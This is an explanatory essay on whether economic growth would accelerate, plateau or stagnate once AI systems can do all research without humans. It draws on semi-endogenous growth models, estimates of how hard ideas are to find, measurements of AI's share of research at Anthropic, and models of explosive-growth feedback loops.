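# Economic growth once AI research no longer needs humans: acceleration, plateau or stagnation

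## What would it mean for progress to stop depending on human researchers?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Over decades, growth per person comes mostly from better technology, including medicines, machines, software and ways of organising work. People have so far done nearly all the research behind these improvements, which is why growth models treat the number of researchers as a main influence on how fast technology improves. AI systems now do part of this research, especially research to develop the next AI systems. If they came to do all of it, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many people an economy can educate and employ.

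No established field studies economic growth after AI research stops needing humans. Relevant work comes from economists' models of growth, forecasts of AI progress, measurements from inside AI companies, physics, and research on how statisticians track living standards. Writers in these areas often mean different things by "progress", so the term needs careful definition.

### The handoff

The handoff is the point after which research can continue at full pace without any human contribution. New technology would then arrive just as quickly if every human researcher stopped work, though people might still take part in research and might own the laboratories.

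A great deal of automation can happen before the handoff. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works on its own). At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads under human supervision. Only a score of 5 on every task would resemble the handoff.

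Forecasters have proposed several milestones that are easy to confuse. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. People would still do other parts of the research. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how much progress would slow if the humans left. In every major sector of the economy the answer has always been 100%, since even a farm full of modern machinery produces nothing if nobody works on it. Cotra calls the first point at which the loss falls below 100% "adequacy", because machines can then continue without people, however slowly. "Full automation" of AI research comes much later, when firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold that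 Cotra admits is arbitrary. The handoff requires that removing humans not slow progress at all, and it covers all research, not only research on AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places another milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company can pass this milestone and still benefit from its human researchers. Suppose that people alone would make 10 units of progress a year, AIs alone 12, and the two together 20. The company has passed the milestone, but firing its human researchers would cut progress from 20 units to 12, a loss of 40%.

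Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if some steps of innovation still require people, AI could even slow growth or end it. This could happen through "business stealing", where a rival takes an innovator's customers. If AI makes this easier, inventing becomes less profitable, and firms invest less in the human research that the remaining steps need. That particular danger disappears once no step depends on human research.

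### Why ideas drive growth

Any number of bakers can follow the same recipe at once, but each needs oven space. Economists call ideas such as recipes nonrival because one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so a single idea can raise the output of every worker who uses it. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, using the designs it already has. If the designs improve too, output more than doubles. Adding machines without more workers or new ideas works less well, because a worker's tenth machine adds less output than the first.

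The usual measure of technology in growth models is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of capital and labour. In a standard version,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, α is the weight of capital in production, and A is TFP. Suppose α is one third, and in some year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. The combined inputs have grown by about 1.7%, so TFP has grown by about 1.3%. Economists compute TFP as this remainder, and it therefore also picks up better management and errors in the data.

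The ideas production function links research to the growth of A:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more effort at the same moment increases the output of ideas. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work; at λ = 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the growth. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast research gets harder as technology advances. At β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. The equation omits a constant factor on the right-hand side that sets the units.

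If λ = 1, β = 1 and the research workforce never grows, technology that starts at 100 and rises by 2 in the first year will rise by 2 every year after that. Its growth rate falls from 2% at the start to 1% when the level reaches 200, and keeps falling. To hold growth at 2%, research effort must grow by 2% a year, or faster if β is higher. Economists disagree about the size of β, and estimates differ between industries.

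The handoff changes R in this equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of total human research effort at less than 5% a year. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution, and estimates that on the trends of the time this number would grow at least 25-fold a year. That figure is the product of a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing hardware available to run AI and a 10-fold annual fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. Nobody expects 25-fold annual growth to last. But even a small fraction of it would be far outside the range over which economists have observed the relation between R and growth, so extrapolating λ and β that far is speculative.

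### Acceleration, plateau and stagnation

Each of the outcomes in question has a growth rate and a level, and it takes both to tell them apart.

Acceleration means the growth rate of technology rises. At 1% a year, technology doubles in about 70 years, and at 10% in about seven. A single rise from one steady rate to a higher one counts as acceleration. In explosive growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

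On a plateau, the growth rate falls towards zero because technology is approaching a ceiling, and the level of technology stays high. The limiting case is technological maturity, when nearly every physically possible useful technology has been developed. In stagnation, the growth rate also falls towards zero, but technology is still well short of what is possible. The worked example above, with its fixed research workforce, is a mild case of stagnation because technology improves every year, but by an ever smaller percentage. Growth figures alone can't distinguish a plateau from stagnation without knowledge of how much is left to discover.

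An economy can also pass through more than one of these outcomes. Fast enough acceleration brings a plateau closer because the economy approaches the ceiling sooner.

### Technology, output and living standards

Acceleration, plateau and stagnation can each describe technology, total output or human living standards, which do not always move together. If a laboratory designs a better battery that no factory yet makes, technology advances but output and living standards do not. A country can raise output without new technology or any gain for households by building more power stations of an old design to run more machines that make machines. A tax reform that moves income from a few owners to many families can improve most people's living standards while technology and output stay the same.

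TFP falls between the first two, since a new technique raises it only once producers use that technique. A burst of discovery after the handoff might not raise TFP until factories, permits and customers catch up.

### Weak links

A burst of progress in one activity raises total output more if that activity can easily replace others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is near zero, the inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of the other.

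Consider a software project with two equally weighted tasks, writing code and checking it, and an elasticity of 0.5. The standard formula then reduces to

total = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ writing + ½ ÷ checking).

With one unit of each task, the total is 1. If AI makes writing code ten times as productive and checking stays the same, the total rises to about 1.8. A hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98, and even infinite code would only double it, because the project still has one unit of checking. Checking is a weak link, meaning a task that more of the other tasks cannot replace, so the slowest such task limits the whole project. If the elasticity of substitution were exactly 1, the hundredfold improvement would raise the total tenfold, and further improvements would raise it without limit.

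Aghion and colleagues argue from historical experience that weak links should be taken seriously. They start with economist Joseph Zeira's model, in which tasks combine with an elasticity of 1 and automation moves tasks from labour to capital. Long-run growth in output per worker is then g ÷ (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A and α, capital's weight, is the share of tasks that firms have automated. If g is 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds lifts growth from 1.5% to 3%. The model therefore implies that about 200 years of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

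Aghion and colleagues resolve the puzzle with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow sectors take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues show that this can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete, and that the same effect within research can prevent explosive growth. While research still needs humans, the steps they perform may be the bottleneck. Automating those steps would speed up progress only until it reached the next bottleneck, which might be a slow experiment or something outside research altogether. Economists have simulated growth with such bottlenecks, and their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution they assume.

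### How far the handoff has gone

The best public figures cover AI research at one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but ran none of it fully autonomously.

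To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level, so Anthropic's model was grading its own contribution. The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate how abrupt the change was, because a modest improvement can move many tasks at once from the level where AI collaborates to the level where it leads. And if some research tasks are weak links that hold back the rest, the share of tasks that AI leads is a poor guide to how much faster research as a whole moves.

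METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

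AI working alone did much worse in a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result for a single technique, but unlike a task-by-task index, it tests a research project from start to finish.

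The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless expects the remaining distance to close quickly. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most bullish of them had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the change was METR's report, from which they infer that AI progress is now 1.7 times its historical pace. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. That is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to treat the new date as tentative, because the group has not settled on why its model was wrong. One of their supporting methods reaches late 2027 by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels, which works only if the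 last tasks to automate are not much harder than the first.

The forecast is about AI research inside a company, where much of the work happens on computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a smaller speedup in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Even if the forecast is right, research as a whole could stop depending on humans well after AI research does.

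## Are human researchers what limits growth now?

Automating research can speed up technological progress only if a shortage of researchers is holding it back. One reason to think so is that human research effort is hard to increase quickly. Raising and training a researcher takes about twenty years, most researchers work around eight hours a day, and nobody can invest in extra births and collect the return. But R in the ideas production function stands for research effort from any source, so machines that did the same work cheaply would remove the constraint.

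The claim is about technology, but it sounds broader because growth models are usually built so that output per person and living standards follow technology. Some of the evidence against the claim comes from the output of firms.

### Why steady growth needs ever more research

Write g for the growth rate of technology, so that g = R^λ × A^(−β). For g to stay constant, the rise in research effort has to offset the rise in A. If research effort grows at rate r, then R^λ grows at λ × r. If technology grows at rate g, then A^β grows at β × g. Setting these equal gives

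g = λ × r ÷ β.

Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. Research inside the economy produces the growth, but the long-run pace depends on how fast research effort can expand. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that β is 3.1 for the US economy. With that value and λ = 1, research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technology growth of about 1.3% a year. A one-off doubling of research effort would raise g temporarily, until the higher level of technology brought it back to the same rate.

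Harder ideas therefore do not end growth by themselves, a point that the draft essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes in its title. Growth fades when research effort stops keeping up. Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. Then g changes only because A rises, and it shrinks at the proportional rate β × g. In calculus terms, dg/dt = −β × g², and the solution is

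g(t) = g0 ÷ (1 + β × g0 × t),

where g0 is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years since. From 1.3%, with β = 3.1, growth halves in about 25 years and falls to about 0.26% after a century. Technology then stands 68% above its starting level, whereas a century of steady 1.3% growth would have multiplied it more than 3.6 times. Even so, the level never stops rising.

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, has asked what happens if the population falls. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) summarises his argument. Living standards in the United States have grown by about 2% a year over the past 75 years, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. The rest came from more education, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people doing research. None of these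 can continue for ever. The share of people doing research, for example, cannot pass 100%. Once these gains stop, living standards would grow by only about 0.3% a year if the population grew at 1% a year.

A shrinking population does worse. If research effort falls by 1% a year from the same starting point as before, the ideas production function implies that technology never rises more than 68% above its initial level. All future research would add only as much as a constant workforce would add in its next hundred years. Jones calculates that with a population falling 1% a year, growth in world GDP would reach zero after between 85 and 250 years. That would be stagnation rather than a plateau, because growth would end for lack of people while there were still discoveries to make.

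### The loop between people and ideas

For most of history, higher output produced more researchers because it produced more people. Better ploughs and new crops fed more children, some of whom grew up to make further improvements. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population would contain more geniuses and more talented contributors to knowledge. Growth speeds up if a larger population produces more ideas and those ideas allow the population to grow further.

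The long-run record roughly fits this account. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence puts world economic growth at about 3% a year in recent decades, about 1% around 1800 and below 0.1% far enough back. It estimates that some 20 million people now work in research and development, perhaps 1,000 times the research effort of two thousand years ago. This estimate assumes that the population is about 30 times larger and the share of researchers about 30 times higher. The comparison of shares is with 1800, because no one counted researchers in the ancient world. Many early improvements must also have come from farmers and craftsmen rather than researchers. Literacy, trade and scientific institutions grew over those centuries too, so the record cannot show how much of the acceleration came from the number of researchers alone.

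The demographic transition broke the loop. As countries grew richer, families began having fewer children, and extra output raised incomes per person instead of increasing the population. Research effort could still grow because a larger share of the population went to university and into laboratories.

Machines that do research would restore the link. A company could spend part of its revenue on chips, run more AI researchers on them, use the resulting ideas to raise output, and spend part of that on more chips. The post on Planned Obsolescence offers a guess that very capable AI would raise the world's research effort more than a hundredfold. The guess assumes that the chips needed to train a hypothetical GPT-8 could run about 3 billion copies of it. Because the copies never sleep, they would do the work of 9 billion people on eight-hour days. If 2 billion of those 9 billion worked on research,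 they would outnumber today's human researchers by 100 to 1, before any allowance for greater skill or speed. The estimate relies on extrapolating over four generations of models, so the exact number matters less than the fact that a human workforce could not grow in any comparable way. But if research effort jumped a hundredfold and then stopped rising, growth would fade just as it does with a fixed human workforce. Whether the restored link could overcome that fading depends on β, which is much lower for computer chips than for the economy as a whole.

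### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value β = 3.1 implies that research gets harder very quickly. Bloom and colleagues reached it by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth that a given number of researchers produces. They took a measure of improvement, such as TFP for the whole economy or yield per acre for a crop, and divided its growth rate by an "effective number of researchers". They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

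Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort had grown and its productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but only because research on them expanded a great deal. An essay by Clancy in an OECD volume finds broader signs of slowing progress in American agriculture that neither climate nor pests easily explain. For new drugs, the online appendix to Bloom's paper shows that research effort has risen ninefold since 1970, while approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered.

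Across the US economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites this result against forecasts of explosive growth from AI, because any feedback from ideas to more ideas has to overcome this decline in productivity.

The decline could partly reflect who becomes a researcher. If a growing profession draws in less able people, output per researcher falls even when ideas are as easy to find as ever. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues test a related worry, that the average college graduate has become less able. They assume that the wage of a graduate of constant ability rose 1 percentage point a year faster than the data show, which lowers β only to 2.5. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of wages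 also changes little, giving a β of 2.6 and a halving time of 16 years.

A bigger problem is that nobody observes β directly. Bloom and colleagues infer it from the steady-growth formula, dividing the growth of research effort by the growth of productivity. The worked example above, in which 4% growth in effort supports 1.3% growth in technology, therefore doesn't test the theory, because β was chosen to fit those figures. Anything else that held back productivity growth over the same decades, such as weaker competition or worse regulation, also raises the estimate of β and makes ideas look harder to find.

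*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to confidential Census records on American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. It splits the path from research to growth into two steps, from spending to patents and from patents to growth.

They found no general decline on the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Within a given firm, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s. Citations from other firms' patents and counts of unusually novel patents gave broadly similar results, so more trivial patents are unlikely to explain the rise. Earlier studies may have missed the rise because they looked mostly at manufacturers or publicly listed companies. Patents per research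 dollar did fall among listed companies, but their share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period.

The second step also held up. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had in common, after the statistical model accounted for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily.

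Fort and colleagues suspect that part of the decline comes from weaker spillovers, with one firm's ideas doing less to raise other firms' productivity. Firms with more than 10,000 workers regained their large share of the most novel patents over the same years, which might mean they have become better at keeping their ideas from rivals. Fort and colleagues cannot confirm from their data that spillovers weakened, because the shared component also picks up recessions and every other change that hit all firms at once.

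These results conflict with Bloom's less than the titles suggest, because "harder to find" can mean either that each new idea takes more research or that each percentage point of growth does. A workforce of fixed size that produces 100 patents every year adds 10% to a stock of 1,000 but only 5% to a stock of 2,000. Each patent takes the same amount of work as before, but each percentage point of growth takes twice as much. If technology rises in proportion to the stock of patents, this is the case β = 1 again. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates concern the flow of new patents, so more research need not raise the growth rate of the stock. They do find that the American patent stock grew faster over the four decades, but research spending nearly tripled in that time.

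So the firm-level evidence is a good reason to doubt that β is as high as 3.1, but a much weaker reason to think it is zero. The strongest claim for a low β comes from Klüppel and Knott (2023). Their estimates, as reported by Almeida and colleagues, imply a β slightly below zero, which would mean that research gets easier as knowledge accumulates. Klüppel and Knott still find that aggregate research productivity has fallen, and suggest that firms have become worse at organising research.

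Even an accurate estimate of β for human research might not apply to AI. The economist Benjamin Jones has found that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Research may be getting harder partly because each new researcher needs time to learn what earlier ones discovered. An AI system has to learn it too, but its developers can then copy the trained system as often as their hardware allows. How much of β this learning time accounts for is unknown.

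### Something other than researchers

If American research effort has nearly tripled without faster growth, researchers may not be the scarce input. Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, apply this reasoning to AI. They note that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. If the cause is that ideas are harder to find, the economy needs many AI researchers, but if the problem is how ideas spread, those researchers may produce many ideas and only modest growth.

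They offer several candidates for the real obstacle. Ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to others. Slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s has reduced the rate at which people start companies, and new companies often introduce new methods. Large incumbents may also use political connections to protect themselves from competitors, although Goldschlag's earlier work with Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone could not explain the loss of dynamism. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

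These are hypotheses about the cause of the shared component in Fort's data. Goldschlag is one of Fort's coauthors, so the essay is more an interpretation of that study than independent support for it. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), a separate study of American manufacturing, points to a different mechanism. It finds that returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that research results now become obsolete faster and technological rivalry between firms has grown. A firm that invents a better pump takes sales from a rival's older one. Research can then pay each firm well while adding much less to the economy as a whole.

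Data from firms support the claim that more research would raise output. Firms that did more research tended to patent more, and those that patented more tended to grow faster, though neither correlation proves cause. Fort's results are evidence against a separate claim, that growth slowed because there was too little research. Even if that claim is false, a hundredfold increase in research effort could matter a great deal. Its effect would be smaller than a simple formula suggests, because slow diffusion or entrenched incumbents would remain. For the increase to have its full effect, AI would have to ease those obstacles too.

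Weak spillovers depend on patent law and competition, both of which governments can change, whereas β applies whoever runs the economy. If weak spillovers account for much of the measured β, human research may have more room to grow than the fade formula implies, and the case that only machines can prevent stagnation is weaker.

### Growth that has been slowing for decades

World economic growth peaked around 1960 and has since fallen by almost half, which the writer Magnus Vinding takes as evidence against an explosion of any kind. Over the same decades, machines took over calculation, much of manufacturing and many other tasks that matter for growth, often doing them far better than humans can. Vinding argues that if handing such tasks to machines made growth accelerate, some sign of it should have appeared by now. In his view, human thinking is one bottleneck among many, and machines surpass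 it one skill at a time, so growth may never suddenly take off and could keep slowing gently.

Vinding adds that the slowdown looks more serious when time is measured in doublings of the world economy instead of years. The last few decades are a small part of a history of thousands of years, but they contain the last two or three doublings. David Roodman's statistical model of accelerating growth fits the long record well, but it predicted faster growth for recent decades than actually occurred. Vinding also points to technologies that cannot repeat their past gains, such as electric motors that already run at around 90% efficiency.

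World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and on Charles Jones's account economic growth should slow with it. This explanation is incomplete, because research effort kept rising quickly while growth fell. But it means both sides expect growth to decline while humans do the research, so the decline does little to decide between them. Past automation is also an imperfect test, because the steps left to people may have been what held growth back. Vinding replies that machines have bottlenecks of their own.

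The Foundation for American Innovation takes a position between the two. It draws on the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount rises only rarely, when a technology such as electricity spreads. US data show only one such rise in 130 years, around 1930. Between rises, the percentage growth rate drifts down even if nothing has gone wrong, because the same yearly amount is added to a larger total. On this reading, AI would speed up growth strongly but temporarily, and sustained growth of 30% a year remains very unlikely.

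Vinding's own illustration allows for growth several times today's rate. Vinding supposes that the number of industrial robots keeps growing at about 12% a year and that robots come to do most of the economy's work. With innovation per robot declining, total growth would stay below 12%. That rules out an economy that doubles every year, but growth near 12% would double output in about six years.

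The argument also relies on machines taking over gradually, roughly in proportion to their past progress. That is a fair description of factory robots, but it may already be out of date for AI research, because the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose quickly during 2026.

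## When does automated research speed growth up, and when does it fade?

After the handoff, how fast research effort grows depends on how quickly an economy adds chips and how quickly it gets more work from each one. The steady rate of progress is still λ × r ÷ β, where r is the growth rate of research effort, and progress still fades if the AI workforce stops growing.

This example uses λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues for the US economy. If research compute, the stock of computing hardware that runs AI researchers, grows by 50% a year with continuous compounding, TFP grows by about 16% a year. That is twelve times the 1.3% in the earlier example with human researchers. If the stock of chips then stops growing and software stays the same, the fade formula from the previous section gives TFP growth of 2.7% a year after ten years and 0.6% after fifty. After about 23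 years, TFP grows more slowly than it did with human researchers, but after fifty years its level is 2.9 times what it was when the stock of chips stopped growing.

### Growth without new technology

Output can keep growing after technology stops if machines do all the work of production. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less because each one needs people to run it. A robot that can build another robot has no such limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the simplest case, in which output is A × K and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year, output grows at

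s × A − d.

With A = 0.4, a saving rate of 30% and 5% of machines wearing out each year, output grows by 7% a year even if nobody discovers anything. Doubling A would raise growth to 19% a year.

Aghion and colleagues show that when technology also improves, its growth rate is added to this expression. Output growth then depends on both the level of technology and how fast it rises. Even if technology improves by a smaller percentage each year, and so counts as stagnating, it can still make robots multiply faster. If technology grows at a steady rate, the pace at which robots multiply rises exponentially.

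These results assume that machines are the only scarce input. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which land, representing all natural resources, earns 5% of income. In the long run, output in that economy grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times as fast when capital earns one third of income. Technology growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20% a year, but if technology stopped improving, output would eventually stop growing too.

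Fast output growth might also do little for living standards. If robots can build robots but human labour still limits the production of consumer goods, robots can multiply while consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive.

Automating research does not guarantee that factories can run without people. Trammell and Korinek nonetheless expect production to be fully automated eventually, provided this is technically possible, however expensive. Technological progress raises wages but need not raise the price of a robot, so a robot that is too expensive today eventually becomes worth building.

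### When better technology pays for more researchers

As long as production needs workers, growth depends on research. Aghion and colleagues first consider the period when AI performs some research tasks and people perform the rest. They treat the tasks as weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit overall progress. A one-off increase in the automated share then raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the scarce input.

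Growth can stay higher if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, because the same number of people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, β is 0.5 and AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Effective research effort then grows by 2% a year and technology by 4%, even if the number of researchers stays constant. This works only if the stock of machines grows faster than effective research effort. With β above 1 and a constant population, the stock of machines would not grow fast enough, and the economy would run short of machines instead of people.

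Once AI performs every research task, capital replaces people in the ideas production function. If a fixed share of output goes into new machines, research effort rises roughly in proportion to technology. Putting R = A and λ = 1 into the equation gives

growth rate of A = A^(1−β),

which implies

g(t) = g0 ÷ (1 − (1 − β) × g0 × t).

This is the fade formula with 1 − β in place of −β. At β = 3.1, growth still fades, but it takes about 37 years to halve from 1.3% instead of 25. At β = 1, growth is steady because better technology provides just enough extra machines to offset the growing difficulty of research. When β is below 1, growth is explosive. With β = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 4%, technology becomes infinite after 50 years.

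Aghion and colleagues prove that growth also explodes for β below 1 when capital takes time to build up. Real output cannot become infinite, so in practice growth would accelerate until it hit a limit that the model leaves out. They distinguish this from a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite on any given date. Robots that build robots produce the milder kind if their technology improves at a steady rate.

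An explosion need not wait for full automation if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Let f be the automated share of research tasks and α the automated share of production tasks. Growth then explodes if

f ÷ ((1 − α) × β) > 1.

With β = 0.5 and half of each kind of task automated, the left side is 2. With β = 3.1, even full automation of research leads to an explosion only if α is above about 68%, roughly twice capital's present share. If the elasticity is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks short of 100% isn't enough for an explosion, because the remaining human tasks limit growth.

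So the outcome depends heavily on β, and Aghion and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about assuming a low value. Even if AI escapes the growing burden of learning that slows human researchers, people may already have found the easiest ideas, and AI wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

### Two feedback loops

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Chips have improved much more per unit of research than crops or medicines have, and better chips directly enlarge the AI workforce. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries in one sector make the others more productive.

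Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI researchers improve software and chips, so the same spending runs more AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns:

fY + fS ÷ βS + fH ÷ βH + fA ÷ ((1 − α) × βA) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs, where Y stands for goods production, S for software research, H for chip research and A for all other research. Each β measures diminishing returns in its field, with λ set to 1. α is now the weight of ordinary capital in production.

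The effective AI workforce is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip and by the efficiency of the software. To see where the terms come from, suppose this workforce grows by 1%.

- Research effort on software rises by fS%, which eventually raises the level of software by fS ÷ βS%. The same reasoning gives a gain of fH ÷ βH% for chip designs.
- Other research raises general technology by fA ÷ βA%. Output rises by more than that, because firms reinvest some of the gain in machines, and this is why the last term is divided by 1 − α.
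- AI workers also produce goods directly, which adds fY% to output once firms have reinvested. The economy can then buy more chips in proportion to the total rise in output.

If these gains add up to more than 1%, the first increase in the AI workforce leads to a larger second one, and growth accelerates. If they add up to less, each increase is smaller than the last and the effect dies out. For an economy with only one kind of research, the condition from Aghion and colleagues uses only the final term.

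Reasonable starting values are βS ≈ 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and α = 1/3. The table shows how much automation the condition requires at these values.

| What AI automates | Sum of the terms, for an automated share f | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research equally | 7.5 × f | above 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | above 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 × f | above 20% |
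| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% only reaches the border |

These thresholds are below the 26% in Anthropic's automation index, but the index doesn't measure the f in the condition, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%. If the people who supervise Claude's work are a weak link, adding AI workers may increase research effort much less than the index suggests. The index also doesn't cover research on chips, where the thresholds are lowest.

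The low thresholds depend mostly on chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.5 in the first row. Trammell and Korinek explain that βH = 0.2 comes from the semiconductor research workforce growing only one fifth as fast as chip efficiency. This comparison attributes the whole efficiency gain to chip researchers, although they also drew on advances in materials, optics and software. If βH were 1, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would be about 29% instead of 13%. Software research alone would still only reach the border.

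Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI fully automates software research and performs 5% of the tasks in every other sector. With parameters based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. With the values above, the terms add up to about 1.32, which is over the threshold of 1. Software alone contributes 1, so the sum exceeds the threshold only because of the 5% automation elsewhere. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would fall to 0.99 and growth would eventually fade.

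The six-year figure therefore depends on AI doing all software research and at least a little of everything else, on software not getting much harder to improve, and on technology having no ceiling. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks between tasks do not overturn the result if automation advances quickly enough. The remaining human work then shrinks before it can hold up the rest, as in the example with researchers who concentrate on fewer tasks.

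### Why other models do not explode

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), AI also does all the research, yet growth settles at a steady rate. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. Output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of compute, since compute also produces goods. With compute growing by 50% a year and β = 3.1, technology grows by 16% and output by 66%. Output would grow by only 16% if all compute went into research, and by 50% if all of it went into production. This growth doesn't require more people, so a falling population doesn't cause the stagnation that Charles Jones derives from it.

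Two of Restrepo's assumptions rule out an explosion. He sets the growth rate of compute from outside the model, so higher output or better chip designs cannot raise it. He also assumes that the compute an AI needs for each task falls to a fixed minimum, so software eventually stops improving. These assumptions remove both feedback loops in Davidson's model. Without them, technology follows a given path of compute, as in the example that opens this section.

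Both assumptions are plausible for the very long run, since every task takes some computation and total compute is physically limited. Over the next decade, the assumption about compute is hard to defend, because AI companies already buy more chips when better models bring in more revenue or attract more investors. It is also unknown how close software is to the minimum computation its tasks require. If it is still far away, Restrepo's steady growth might not begin until after a period of acceleration.

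Restrepo also calculates that about 24% of compute should go to research in the long run, given the same growth rate and β, a discount rate of 2% a year and a standard assumption about how people value extra consumption. If an economy starts with less science than its resources could support, the share should begin higher and then fall. A burst of progress from moving compute from production to research would therefore be temporary.

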